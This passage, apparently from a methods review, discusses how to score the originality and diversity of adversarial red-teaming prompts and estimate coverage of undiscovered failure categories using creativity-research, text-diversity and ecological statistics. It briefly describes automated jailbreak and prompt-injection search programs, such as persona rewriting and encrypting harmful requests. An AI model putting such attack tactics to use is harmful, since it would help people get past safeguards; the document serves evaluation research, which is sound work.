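Agreement between the two approaches varies. In four datasets, Bangash and colleagues' tiered rarity scores correlated with human ratings at .42 to .77. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* (2026) reports a correlation of .81 between sample-based and expert-referenced originality scores. Scores based on written criteria for novelty correlated at .83 with the sample-based scores and .89 with the expert-referenced ones. Written criteria could be useful to a red team too small to form a decent pool.

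### Semantic distance and trained scorers

Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the object and the answer, so a use for a box scores high if it has little connection to boxes. *SemDis* calculates it with five models of word meaning. In its first study, 171 adults listed uses for a box and a rope, and semantic distance correlated at .91 with human creativity ratings.

That figure is a correlation between two latent variables, which the researchers estimated from what several raters had in common and what the five models had in common. Correlations between a single rater and a single model scoring the same object ranged from .21 to .57.

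The result also depended on how the software combined the words of an answer. Multiplying their vectors gave the correlation of .91, but adding them gave −.37. People tended to rate longer answers as more creative, and multiplication gave longer answers higher distances, while addition gave them lower ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a bias towards length that happens to match people's own.

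Semantic distance cannot separate an original answer from an irrelevant one. *SemDis* describes an earlier experiment in which people gave common, creative or random answers to a word task, and the random answers had the greatest distance. Distance also does not always match rarity. In the illustrative cardboard-box list, "chair" has a distance of 0.91 although a fifth of the sample gave it. "Tool to measure a room" has the lowest distance of all 11 valid uses, 0.75, although only one person in 143 thought of it.

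Adversarial prompts also have no given object, such as a box or brick, to measure distance from, so a reference point has to be chosen. Distance from a plain version of the harmful request would mostly show how heavily the writer disguised it. Distance from the nearest prompt in a pool is closer to originality, but it has the problems of both pools and embeddings. A string of random characters would probably score high on both measures.

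Researchers can also train a model to imitate human ratings. Organisciak and colleagues trained GPT-3 on people's originality ratings for uses of objects. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* that the model's scores correlated at .81 with human judgements overall. For their own experiment, they chose the five objects with the highest correlations, .88 to .91 (tire, pants, shoe, table and bottle). Kumar and colleagues chose the same five for the same reason.

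Those objects were a sensible choice, but a red-teamer can't restrict a test to the harms that a scorer handles well. Bangash and colleagues warn that models trained on one task or dataset often do poorly on another. A scorer for adversarial prompts would need to be trained on rated adversarial prompts, then tested on harm topics and tactics absent from that training. Bangash and colleagues also cite work in which a language model without such training gave creativity ratings that had little or no correlation with human labels, so asking one to do the scoring isn't a safe substitute.

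### Why adding up originality favours long lists

Each prompt raises a writer's summed originality unless the whole pool used its cell. A therefore scores 3.6, close to B's 4.0, with only two ideas, both of them common. If A filled in the template twice more, once in each cell, A's total would be 4.2, higher than B's.

| | A, all 12 prompts | A, copies merged | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 12 | 2 | 6 |
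| Flexibility | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Summed originality | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Mean originality | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Mean of the two most original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

Merging copies greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A third writer with 30 separate ideas, all in the cell that 8 writers used, would score 6.0 in total and easily beat B.

Psychologists call the overlap between fluency and uniqueness scores the fluency confound. Hocevar demonstrated it in 1979, and Silvia and colleagues found it in the field's best-known data. The two scores correlated at .89 in a reanalysis of a classic 1965 study, and the median correlation was .88 in the large sample that provides norms for the Torrance tests. At correlations this high, the two scores give almost the same information.

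Torrance and others defended the correlation between originality and fluency by arguing that creative people really do produce many ideas. Silvia and colleagues call this "an admission of psychometric defeat", because the test then can't show whether the two differ. The defence is weaker still for adversarial prompts, since anyone can produce a long list with a template. Counting only ideas with a frequency below a threshold such as 5% doesn't remove the correlation, because a person who gives more answers has more chances to give a rare one.

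Some of the correlation comes purely from adding up. Forthmann, Szardenings and Holling (2018), in *Understanding the confounding effect of fluency in divergent thinking scores*, revisited average scores as a way to quantify this part. *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores* applies a formula for the correlation to expect if a person's average score had nothing to do with their fluency:

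expected correlation = (mean summed score ÷ mean fluency) × (standard deviation of fluency ÷ standard deviation of summed score)

Suppose writers produce 20 prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and their summed originality averages 12, with a standard deviation of 7. The formula gives (12 ÷ 20) × (10 ÷ 7), or about .86. Prolific writers would have much higher originality totals even if their prompts were no more original on average than anyone else's.

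On the verbal test in *Gender Differences*, the formula gave correlations of 1.14 for flexibility and 1.10 for elaboration, so the confound isn't limited to originality. No real correlation can exceed 1, so the formula's assumption must have failed for these scores. For flexibility, this is probably because each extra idea is less likely than the one before to open a new category, which lowers the average per idea as the list grows.

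### Averages, best ideas and equal samples

The simplest remedy is to divide by the number of ideas. Mean originality is 0.30 for A and 0.67 for B, and copying all of A's ideas the same number of times would not change A's mean. But the mean falls whenever a writer adds a fairly common idea to a list of rare ones. If B deleted everything except the rarest prompt, B's mean would rise to 0.90, though the set would be much less useful.

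The average doesn't show repetition either. Six rewordings of B's rarest prompt would also average 0.90. Ashkinaze and colleagues distinguish creativity, a property of an idea, from diversity, a property of a set. In their experiment with more than 800 people, seeing many AI-written examples made people's ideas more diverse but no more original on average. A report therefore has to include mean originality alongside fluency and flexibility, not instead of them.

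Best-k scoring counts only each writer's k best ideas, which suits a red team that wants only a few striking attacks. If the researcher picks those ideas by score, writers with long lists have an advantage again. If each prompt has a 10% chance of landing in a rare cell, a writer of six prompts has a 47% chance of at least one such prompt, and a writer of 60 is almost certain to have one.

Scoring only the two responses that writers choose as their best avoids most of the influence of fluency. Silvia and colleagues report that these top-two scores had only modest, occasionally negative, correlations with fluency. However, people don't always recognise their best work. In the cardboard-box illustration, the person's chosen pair has an average rating of 4.0, while the two highest-rated responses average 4.5.

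A score from one or two ideas is also less reliable. *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!* cites a study where average scores had a reliability of .87 across six tasks, but scores from the single best idea had a reliability below .60, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper's solution uses the weaker ideas to stabilize the estimate of the best one. It ranks each person's ideas from most to least original, numbers the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and fits a line to the scores. The line's height at rank 0 is the estimated originality of the person's best idea.

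For B, a simple version of this line gives 0.88, close to the observed 0.90. The full model estimates everyone's lines together. In two studies that asked people for uses for objects, it could make best-idea and top-two scores more precise than averages. Comparing two writers doesn't require such a model, but it might be worthwhile for ranking dozens of red-teamers on a few prompts each.

The remaining option is to compare random samples of equal size, as Damianakis and Psounis did with attack programs. For summed rarity, this gives the same ranking as the mean, since six random prompts from A total 1.8 on average, compared with 4.0 for B. Sampling is more useful for flexibility, because dividing by the number of prompts doesn't correct that score properly.

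Comparing samples of equal size works poorly when one list is very short. After merging, A has only two ideas, so the samples can contain no more than two. A's pair covers 2 cells and a random pair of B's covers 1.93 on average, so the writers look almost equally flexible. Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues found in *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments* that the alternatives to summing reduce the influence of fluency, but no scoring method can recover ideas that a writer never produced. *The Dynamics of Creative Ideation* points out that people who give fewer answers have fewer opportunities to show their originality.

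It is better to ask every writer for the same number of distinct ideas at the start than to correct for unequal lists afterward. If the lists are already unequal, the same number of prompts should be sampled at random from each. People's later ideas are usually more creative than their first few, so taking only everyone's first six prompts would discard the best part of the longer lists.

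## Measuring the diversity of a whole set automatically

Coding ideas by hand is practical for a few hundred prompts, but an automated attacker can write thousands in a day. Red-teaming papers therefore tend to report measures that software can calculate from the text or from category labels. They mostly don't test how well these measures work on adversarial prompts. Researchers have tested the measures on Wikipedia sentences, news summaries and product ideas, so the lessons below are largely extrapolated to adversarial prompts.

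### Shared words

A common measure in automated red teaming is 1 minus Self-BLEU. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how much of a text's wording also appears in a reference text. Self-BLEU uses the other texts in the same set as the references. *PBBQ* (2025), which introduces a Persian-language bias benchmark, defines it as the average BLEU score of each text against all the others. Subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with variety:

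diversity = 1 − (1/n) × Σ BLEU(prompt i, all other prompts)

If BLEU counts only single words, a ten-word prompt scores about 0.7 when seven of its words appear elsewhere in the set.

Papers calculate Self-BLEU differently. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes it as a comparison between pairs of texts, which can give a very different result from comparing each text with all the others at once. For example, a set might contain five copies each of two prompts that have no words in common. Comparing each prompt with all the others at once gives a diversity of 0, because every prompt has an exact copy among them. Comparing pairs gives 5/9, because each prompt matches only four of the other nine.

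Measured diversity also depends on the length of the word sequences counted. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) counts single words and reports a diversity of 0.59 for its baseline attack program. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports Self-BLEU scores between 0 and 0.05 for news summaries from six language models, which means a diversity of at least 0.95. The summaries probably aren't that much more varied than the attacks. Standard BLEU also counts longer word sequences, which seldom recur, so counting them raises the measured diversity.

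Of the four divergent-thinking scores, originality is the closest to 1 minus Self-BLEU, which compares each prompt with the others in the set. But 1 minus Self-BLEU measures the originality of the wording, so a writer can raise it by replacing words with synonyms.

A faster way to check for repetition is to compress the whole set with ordinary file-compression software and divide the original size by the compressed size. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting this ratio alongside Self-BLEU, and calculating it again after replacing each word with its part of speech. The part-of-speech ratio should be good at exposing templates, since a template has nearly the same grammar whichever group or letter fills its slots.

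### Distances between embeddings

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between the embeddings of two prompts, usually 1 minus their cosine similarity:

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs of prompts

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare attack programs. The paper's own program, which writes prompts from the viewpoints of many personas, scores 0.83 on its harder set. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests by encrypting them, scores 0.29.

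They also measure how far the prompts are from the seed prompts, the plain requests that most attack programs start from. CodeChameleon scores a fairly high 0.75 on this measure. But distance from the seeds is a poor substitute for distance between the prompts, because a program can move every prompt far from its seed and still produce a monotonous set if it changes them all in the same way.

Each prompt's average distance from the rest is a kind of originality score, so the mean pairwise distance resembles mean originality within the set.

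Nearest-neighbour distance, also called Chamfer distance, uses only the closest other prompt:

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/n) × Σ (distance from prompt i to the closest other prompt)

This measure is also the closest to originality, but a prompt with a single near-copy adds almost nothing to the score, however unusual it is. The measure is therefore good at revealing near-duplicates but bad at counting ideas. A set of five ideas, each written twice, scores 0, and so does a set of one idea written ten times. Researchers should merge exact copies before using it.

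### Evenness across categories

Shannon entropy and the Gini-Simpson index show how evenly the prompts fill the categories, which flexibility ignores. Both use the share p of the prompts in each category:

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ p ln p

Gini-Simpson index: G = 1 − Σ p²

Entropy is 0 when every prompt is in one category and ln K when the prompts are spread evenly over K categories, so dividing it by ln K scales it to between 0 and 1. Raising e to the power of the entropy H gives the effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two prompts drawn at random belong to different categories.

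Suppose a researcher sorts two sets of 100 prompts into ten harm topics. The first set has 91 prompts about fraud and one about each of the other nine topics. The second has 50 about fraud and 50 about harassment.

| | 91 on one topic, 1 on each of nine | 50 on each of two topics |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 10 | 2 |
| Entropy, H | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Entropy divided by ln 10 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Effective number of topics | 1.65 | 2 |
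| Gini-Simpson index | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The first set scores better on flexibility, and the second scores better on all the other measures. A developer who wants at least one example of every harm would reasonably prefer the first set, while one who wants a reliable success rate for more than one topic would prefer the second.

Both measures are closest to flexibility, but they account for how evenly the prompts are spread across categories. The Gini-Simpson index also resembles mean originality, because it equals the average rarity of the prompts when a prompt's rarity is defined as 1 minus its category's share of the set.

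### The Vendi score

Entropy needs categories, and putting prompts into categories discards any differences within them. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extend the idea of an effective number to sets without labels. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fill an n × n table, K, with the similarity between every pair of prompts. Each prompt has a similarity of 1 to itself.
2. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues, λ. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions.
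3. Treat the eigenvalues as if they were category shares, and calculate exp(−Σ λ ln λ).

The Vendi score is 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. A score of 6 means the set is as diverse as six completely dissimilar prompts. If the similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories, the score equals the effective number of categories in the table above.

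Two sets of ten prompts show how this differs from mean pairwise distance. The first has two clusters of five identical prompts, with a similarity of 0 between the clusters. Of its 45 pairs, the 20 within a cluster have a distance of 0 and the 25 between clusters have a distance of 1, so the mean distance is 25/45, or 5/9. In the second set, every pair has a similarity of 4/9, so the mean distance is also 5/9.

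The first set has two eigenvalues of 1/2 and eight of 0. Its entropy is ln 2, so its Vendi score is 2. The second set has one eigenvalue of (1 + 9 × 4/9)/10 = 1/2 and nine of (1 − 4/9)/10 = 1/18. Its entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 18 = ln 6, so its Vendi score is 6.

| | Two clusters of five copies | Ten prompts with similarity 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 5/9 |
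| Vendi score | 2 | 6 |

Mean pairwise distance doesn't distinguish a set with two ideas from a set with ten related ones. For example, a set with five copies each of two prompts at distance 1 from each other has a mean distance of 5/9, and so can a set of ten different but related prompts. Merging the copies raises the first set's mean to 1, so it scores higher than the second set despite having only two ideas. The first set's Vendi score is 2 both before and after merging.

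Mean distance also has a ceiling. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) notes that measures of this type have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, while the Vendi score can rise as high as the number of items. With ten equally common and unrelated kinds of prompt, two random draws differ 90% of the time. Doubling the number of kinds to twenty raises this only to 95%, but it doubles the Vendi score from 10 to 20.

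If the similarity function compares items by their ideas, the Vendi score comes closest to fluency, since it estimates how many distinct ideas the set effectively contains. If the function compares items by category, the score is closer to flexibility. Neither version measures quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a quality measure.

Researchers also need to say which version of the score they used. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of scores whose order determines how much weight common items get. The usual score has order 1. At order 2, which corresponds to the Gini-Simpson index, the second set scores 3.6 instead of 6.

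### A benchmark for the measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on sets whose relative diversity they already knew. They separated three components of diversity:

- Variety is the number of categories.
- Balance is how evenly the items fill them.
- Disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

For each component, they built sequences of five sets in which only that component changed. To vary disparity, for example, they took 50 Wikipedia topics from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader domains. Each set had 10,000 sentences. They then checked whether each measure ranked the five sets in the right order.

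Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated data, but its average correlation with the correct order fell by about half on real sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using it at all. Graph Entropy, which they calculate from a network of the embeddings, did best on real text, with an average correlation of 0.88. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. They recommend nearest-neighbour distance for measuring variety specifically, and the Vendi score as the second choice when no single component matters most.

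No measure responded to only one component, so a higher score doesn't show whether a set has more topics or just a more even spread. The benchmark also tested only rankings, so it can't show whether a Vendi score of 40 is twice as good as 20 in practice.

### When wording passes for meaning

Similarity scores that reflect wording distort measures of a whole set's diversity as well as the search for duplicates. In the fitness study by Deng, Brucks and Toubia, the two suggestions to eat more fruit have a similarity of 0.37, which gives the pair a Vendi score of 1.86. The smart kettlebell and smart jump rope, which are different ideas, have a similarity of 0.71 and a Vendi score of only 1.51, so the pair that repeats an idea is scored as more diverse.

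People vary their phrasing more than models do, so this error could make crowdworkers' prompts look more diverse than a model's even when their ideas are no more diverse.

However, wording doesn't distort every embedding measure equally. Deng, Brucks and Toubia compared the diversity of people's and GPT-4o's ideas in samples of 100 ideas, and divided each difference by the variation between samples to make the measures comparable. The resulting gap was 5.0 to 6.8 on their three category measures, and 16.4 on an embedding measure based on each idea's similarity to the average of the others. It was only 4.6 on another embedding measure, which links ideas with a similarity above 0.80 and counts the resulting groups.

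The choice of measure also affected whether human or model ideas ranked as more diverse. The average-based measure ranked the human ideas above those from every model condition, but the best model condition covered more category combinations than the human ideas did (264 to 208). These results don't prove that the category measures are right, because nobody knows the true difference in diversity.

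One precaution is to collect pairs of prompts that people have judged to express the same idea or different ideas, and check that the encoder (the model that produces the embeddings) gives higher similarities to the same-idea pairs. Another is to have a model rewrite every prompt in the same plain style before embedding it. Rewriting could remove tactics as well as style, so it is better suited to comparing harm topics than comparing tactics.

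### Length, language, encoder and sample size

Longer texts tend to look more repetitive. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, news articles averaging 452 words had a compression ratio of 2.6, and human summaries averaging 52 words had a ratio of 2.3. Length correlated strongly with measures based on the share of unique words, moderately with measures based on pairwise similarity, and weakly with Self-BLEU. These results come from news text, and single-word Self-BLEU may behave differently.

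The paper concludes that scores cannot be meaningfully compared when texts differ in length, and recommends always reporting length. It also tries cutting every text to the length of the shortest. With adversarial prompts, this could remove the request itself, because a long prompt may set up a harmless-looking scenario and put the request at the end. Comparing prompts within bands of similar length would avoid this problem.

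Language can distort the measures in either direction. Translations of one prompt into ten languages might share almost no words, so 1 minus Self-BLEU would be close to its maximum, while a good multilingual encoder would give them nearly identical embeddings. Calculating diversity within each language is therefore safer.

The choice of encoder matters even when the whole set is in one language. Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with one encoder, reasonable on both with a second, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. As they expected, an encoder designed to represent writing style failed to capture differences in meaning. They tested only single sentences and left open whether the results hold for longer texts, a serious limitation for attacks that run to several paragraphs.

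Sample size affects these measures. As a set grows, nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall because each prompt has more chances to have a close neighbour, while the Vendi score tends to rise. Ten prompts with a similarity of 4/9 between every pair have a Vendi score of 6, and a hundred with the same similarity have a score of about 25. Percentages can also change a great deal. The share of unique concepts among GPT-4o's fitness ideas was 86% in samples of 100 but 48% in the full pool of 990.

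Random samples of equal size also solve this problem, as long as they aren't too small. Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the entropy used to compute the Vendi score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

### What red-teaming papers report

The two PersonaTeaming papers and ASPIRE illustrate the two main approaches, measuring the text and counting categories.

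In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests from the viewpoint of personas such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. They produced 2,000 prompts per condition and reported 1 minus Self-BLEU along with two embedding distances. The 2026 version covers six target models and keeps Self-BLEU as its main diversity measure, to match earlier work on automated red teaming. This makes papers easier to compare, but the main diversity score is then based on repeated words.

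The name of one embedding distance, "Distance Nearest", is misleading. *PersonaTeaming* describes it as the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, but the formula takes the difference between the embeddings of each successful prompt and the most similar failed prompt, then averages the distances between all pairs of these differences. If every successful prompt were almost identical to a failed one, the score would be close to 0 even if the successful prompts covered ten unrelated harms.

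The measures sometimes disagree. In the 2025 paper, a revisionist-historian persona lowered word diversity from 0.61 to 0.51 but raised Distance Nearest from 0.92 to 0.96. The disagreement is greater in the 2026 results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where one condition had a word diversity of 0.09, compared with 0.61 for the baseline. Its prompts must have been extremely repetitive, yet its Distance Nearest was 0.96, slightly above the baseline's 0.93. The disagreement may be partly because Distance Nearest covers only successful prompts, while Self-BLEU covers all of them.

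*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for prompt injections against AI agents. It records each successful attack as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as a calendar or a mailbox. The program found 96 different combinations with its strongest attacker model. A version that only followed up known leads had a higher attack success rate than a version that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer combinations (24 against 81), a difference that success rate alone would not have shown.

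He and colleagues also report normalised entropy and the Gini-Simpson index, because entropy is more sensitive to rare categories and Gini-Simpson to dominant ones. They calculate both separately for methods and consequences, which shows a difference between models that a combined score would have obscured. Four attacker models had nearly the same entropy for methods, from 0.77 to 0.79, but ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 for consequences.

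The figures would be easier to interpret if the number of categories were reported with them. The strongest attacker found 43 distinct consequences, with a normalised entropy of 0.903 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736. No distribution over 43 categories can have both values, because an entropy that high implies a Gini-Simpson index above 0.9. The researchers must have used broader types of consequence or averaged over smaller groups.

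ASPIRE calculates these scores from unique vulnerabilities, so they don't show whether the program spent most of its attempts repeating a few attacks. The program also plans its attacks using the same three labels that it later counts. Rule-based checks confirm that the intended consequence occurred, but the method label seems to come from the plan. It would be worth checking that label by labelling the finished attacks blind, as Damianakis and Psounis did.

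### Choosing a measure

A text measure and a category measure work well together because they have different weaknesses. Each score should appear with the number of prompts and their typical length.

| Question | Measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Do the prompts reuse the same words? | 1 − Self-BLEU | Length of word sequences, pairwise or pooled comparison, language |
| Does the set contain near-copies? | Nearest-neighbour distance | Encoder, treatment of exact copies |
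| How far apart are the prompts on average? | Mean pairwise distance | Encoder, distance formula, Vendi score |
| How evenly do the prompts fill known categories? | Entropy and Gini-Simpson index | Number of categories, count in each, coder agreement |
| How many completely different prompts is the set worth? | Vendi score | Similarity function, encoder, order of the score |

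## Estimating coverage and deciding when to stop

Diversity scores describe the prompts a red team has collected but don't show how much the team has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey insects in a rainforest, because a sample rarely contains every species. Software testers have borrowed ecologists' methods for estimating what is missing, and a red team could do the same by treating each successful prompt as an insect and each category of failure as a species. No published study appears to have tried this with red-team prompts, so the methods and nearly all the evidence for them come from ecology and software testing.

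### Three meanings of coverage

Suppose a red team has 200 successful prompts, which coders have sorted into 30 of the 50 categories in a taxonomy. Twelve of these categories contain one prompt each, six contain two each, and the other 12 contain many. The team could describe its coverage in three ways:

- Taxonomy coverage is the share of a list that the prompts reach. It is 30/50, or 60%.
- Sample coverage is the share of failures that belong to categories the team has already found, so common failures count for more. It is about 94%.
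- The number of unseen types is how many categories of failure the team has yet to find. It is at least 12 or so.

The first figure is a simple count, while the other two are estimates.

Red-teaming papers mostly report taxonomy coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts how many of six threat categories its attacks activate. But broad categories are easy to reach. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) includes attacks from all eight categories of its taxonomy but not from every subcategory. A set of attacks can also cover every category but be spread unevenly across them. The students in *Guarding the Guardrails* used all seven families of attack, but 51% of their conversations included the same one, impersonation and fictional scenarios. Coverage scores also don't drop when a set misses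 a harm that isn't in the taxonomy.

Some papers use "coverage" in yet another sense. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "union coverage" as the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. This does not measure how varied those prompts are.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) distinguishes the number of new types a further search will find from the total number of unseen types. A team deciding whether to pay for another week of searching needs only the first number, which is much easier to estimate.

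### Accumulation curves and rarefaction

An accumulation curve plots the number of categories found against the number of successful prompts. It rises steeply at first and flattens as more of the new prompts fall into known categories. Stopping when the curve looks flat is unreliable.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced the ecological estimators to fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find bugs. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image library for a week and counted the distinct paths that the inputs took through the code. Just before six hours, the count seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths. Then AFL suddenly found many more, and by 12 hours the count had reached 4,944.

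*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) plotted week-long fuzzing campaigns on 32 programs using a logarithmic time scale. Coverage reached a plateau for only one program. For most of the others, it rose in a straight line, so each tenfold increase in time added roughly the same amount of coverage. On an ordinary time scale, such a curve looks flat long before the fuzzer stops reaching new code.

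Accumulation curves are more useful for comparing two sets. Rarefaction calculates how many categories a smaller random sample from a set would contain on average. It gives the same result as drawing many equal samples, as Damianakis and Psounis did with attack programs, but uses a formula:

expected categories in m prompts = Σ [1 − C(n − x, m) / C(n, m)]

The sum runs over the categories, x is the number of prompts in a category, n is the size of the full set, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

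In a random half of the 200 prompts, each one-prompt category has a 50% chance of appearing, each two-prompt category has a 75% chance, and the 12 common categories are almost certain to appear. The expected total is 6 + 4.5 + 12, or 22.5 categories. If a rival team reached 25 categories with only 100 successful prompts, its set would be more varied at equal size, even though the full 200 prompts cover 30 categories. Both teams have to use the same coding scheme for the comparison to be valid.

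A small sample misses a larger share of a varied set than of a less varied one, so comparing samples of equal size tends to understate the difference in variety. Böhme cites a 2012 paper by Anne Chao and Lou Jost that compares samples at equal estimated completeness instead.

### The chance of finding something new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a version of this problem while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. Each message depended on a three-letter group that an operator picked from a book, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next group was to be one the codebreakers had never seen.

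The Good-Turing estimate is the number of categories that appear exactly once, f₁, divided by the number of prompts, n:

chance that the next success is in a new category ≈ f₁/n = 12/200 = 6%

To see why, we can treat one of the 200 prompts, chosen at random, as if it hadn't arrived yet. Its category would be new to the team only if no other prompt shared it. That is true of 12 of the 200 prompts, so the chance is 12/200. Strictly, this is the chance after 199 prompts, but one more makes little difference. *Forking* (2026) shows that the expected chance of drawing a new category after n draws exactly equals the expected number of categories that appear once in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

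*When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, checks the estimate on a simplified Enigma simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 letter groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would produce a new group was 40.1%. In the next 1,000 simulated messages, 41.2% produced a new group.

Sample coverage is 1 minus this chance, which gives the 94%. For planning, the inverse of the chance is the number of further successes the team can expect to need to find a new category. At 6%, that is about 17 successes, or about 67 prompts if a quarter of them succeed.

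However, 200 prompts give only a rough estimate. A standard large-sample formula for the variance is [f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂]/n², where f₂ is the number of categories that appear exactly twice. The 95% interval around the 6% estimate runs from about 1% to 11%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) presents an estimator with far less bias than Good-Turing, but most of the error comes from variance, so a red team would probably gain more from adding prompts than from using a better formula.

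### The number of unseen categories

The statistician Anne Chao proposed a lower bound on the total number of species in 1984, now known as Chao1. With S categories seen so far, it is:

total categories ≥ S + f₁²/(2f₂) = 30 + 144/12 = 42

Suppose, as a simple case, that all the rare categories are equally likely and each is expected to appear λ times in the sample. Under the Poisson distribution, the numbers of these categories that appear zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Since 12 categories appear once and six appear twice, λ must be 1. The number that never appear therefore equals the number that appear once, which is 12.

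In practice, some categories are much rarer than others. The rarest mostly don't appear in the sample, so they add to the number of unseen categories but hardly affect f₁ or f₂. This is why 42 is a lower bound. As Liyanage and colleagues explain, any number of extremely rare categories could share the remaining probability, which is 6% in the example. The red team can therefore say that it has found at most about 71% of the categories (30/42), but not how much lower the true share might be.

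Even the bound is imprecise. Chao's variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 33 to 75 categories. The second-order jackknife, another common estimator, adds 2f₁ − f₂ to the number of categories seen and gives 48. Liyanage and colleagues found that jackknife estimators had the smallest bias and variance of the seven they tested on fuzzing. But on programs whose true total was unknown, all seven predicted a maximum that the fuzzers reached and then exceeded.

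Böhme's week-long run of AFL shows how much an estimate can change. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once and 70 exactly twice, which implies a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours, the same formula gives about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high because AFL had recently found many new paths and had not had time to revisit most of them.

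Forecasts over a short period are safer. With an estimated f₀ unseen categories, a standard formula for the number of new ones in m further successes is:

new categories ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁/(n × f₀ + f₁))^m]

With f₀ = 12, doubling the set from 200 to 400 successes should add between seven and eight categories. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the current sample, and forecasts within that limit can also be wrong. After 10 minutes of fuzzing, Böhme forecast that AFL would cover 71.7% of the code's statements at 15 minutes, but it covered 83.3%.

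### Comparing two teams

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many failures both have missed by counting how many they both found. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it with animals they catch, mark, release and catch again.

Suppose team A finds 20 types of failure and team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Team B has found half of A's types. If B is equally good at finding everything else, its 15 types are half of the total:

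total ≈ 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of an estimated 30 types, so about five remain. Chapman's correction for small counts gives almost the same total, (21 × 16 / 11) − 1 ≈ 29.5.

Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect the same design. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces this to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 review sessions. Nobody knew the true number of defects, so they could not check their estimates at the time, and red teams would have the same difficulty.

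The estimate depends heavily on the number of types in common, falling to 25 if there are 12 and rising to 37.5 if there are eight. A disagreement about whether two or three pairs of failures match could therefore change the conclusion from "nearly finished" to "a quarter still missing".

### How broken assumptions bias the estimates

The formulas assume that prompts are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, and that the two teams work independently. Red teaming often breaks these assumptions, and the table shows how this is likely to affect the estimate of how much is left to find.

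| Problem | Good-Turing and Chao1 | Two-team estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A writer rewords a rare attack several times | Too low | No effect |
| Writers copy one another, or teams read the same sources | Too low | Too low |
| Teams divide the topics between them | No clear effect | Too high |
| A generator avoids its earlier ideas | Too high | Little effect |
| A generator gets better at finding new failures | Too low | Unclear |
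| Some failures are much harder to find than others | Chao1 too low | Too low |
| Coders give one failure two labels | Too high | Too high |
| Coders merge different failures | Too low | Too low |

These errors can be large. Suppose that, for six of the 12 categories with one prompt, the writer had added a rewording of that prompt. The set would then have 206 prompts, with six categories appearing once and 12 appearing twice. Good-Turing would fall from 6% to 2.9%, and Chao1 from 42 to 31.5 categories. The team would seem almost finished, although the rewordings had added no new categories.

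Removing every repeat would be worse, because if the team kept only one prompt per category, f₁ would equal n and the estimated chance of a new category would be 100%. The repeats that matter are those where two writers reach the same failure independently. A team should merge each writer's rewordings but record how many writers reached each category.

Eriksson makes a similar point about butterflies. Members of a species tend to cluster, so days of collecting are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies are. For a red team, the natural equivalent of a collecting day is a writer or a session. Suppose 40 writers took part, and 12 categories each came from only one writer. The Good-Turing estimate of the expected number of new categories from the next writer is then 12/40, or 0.3.

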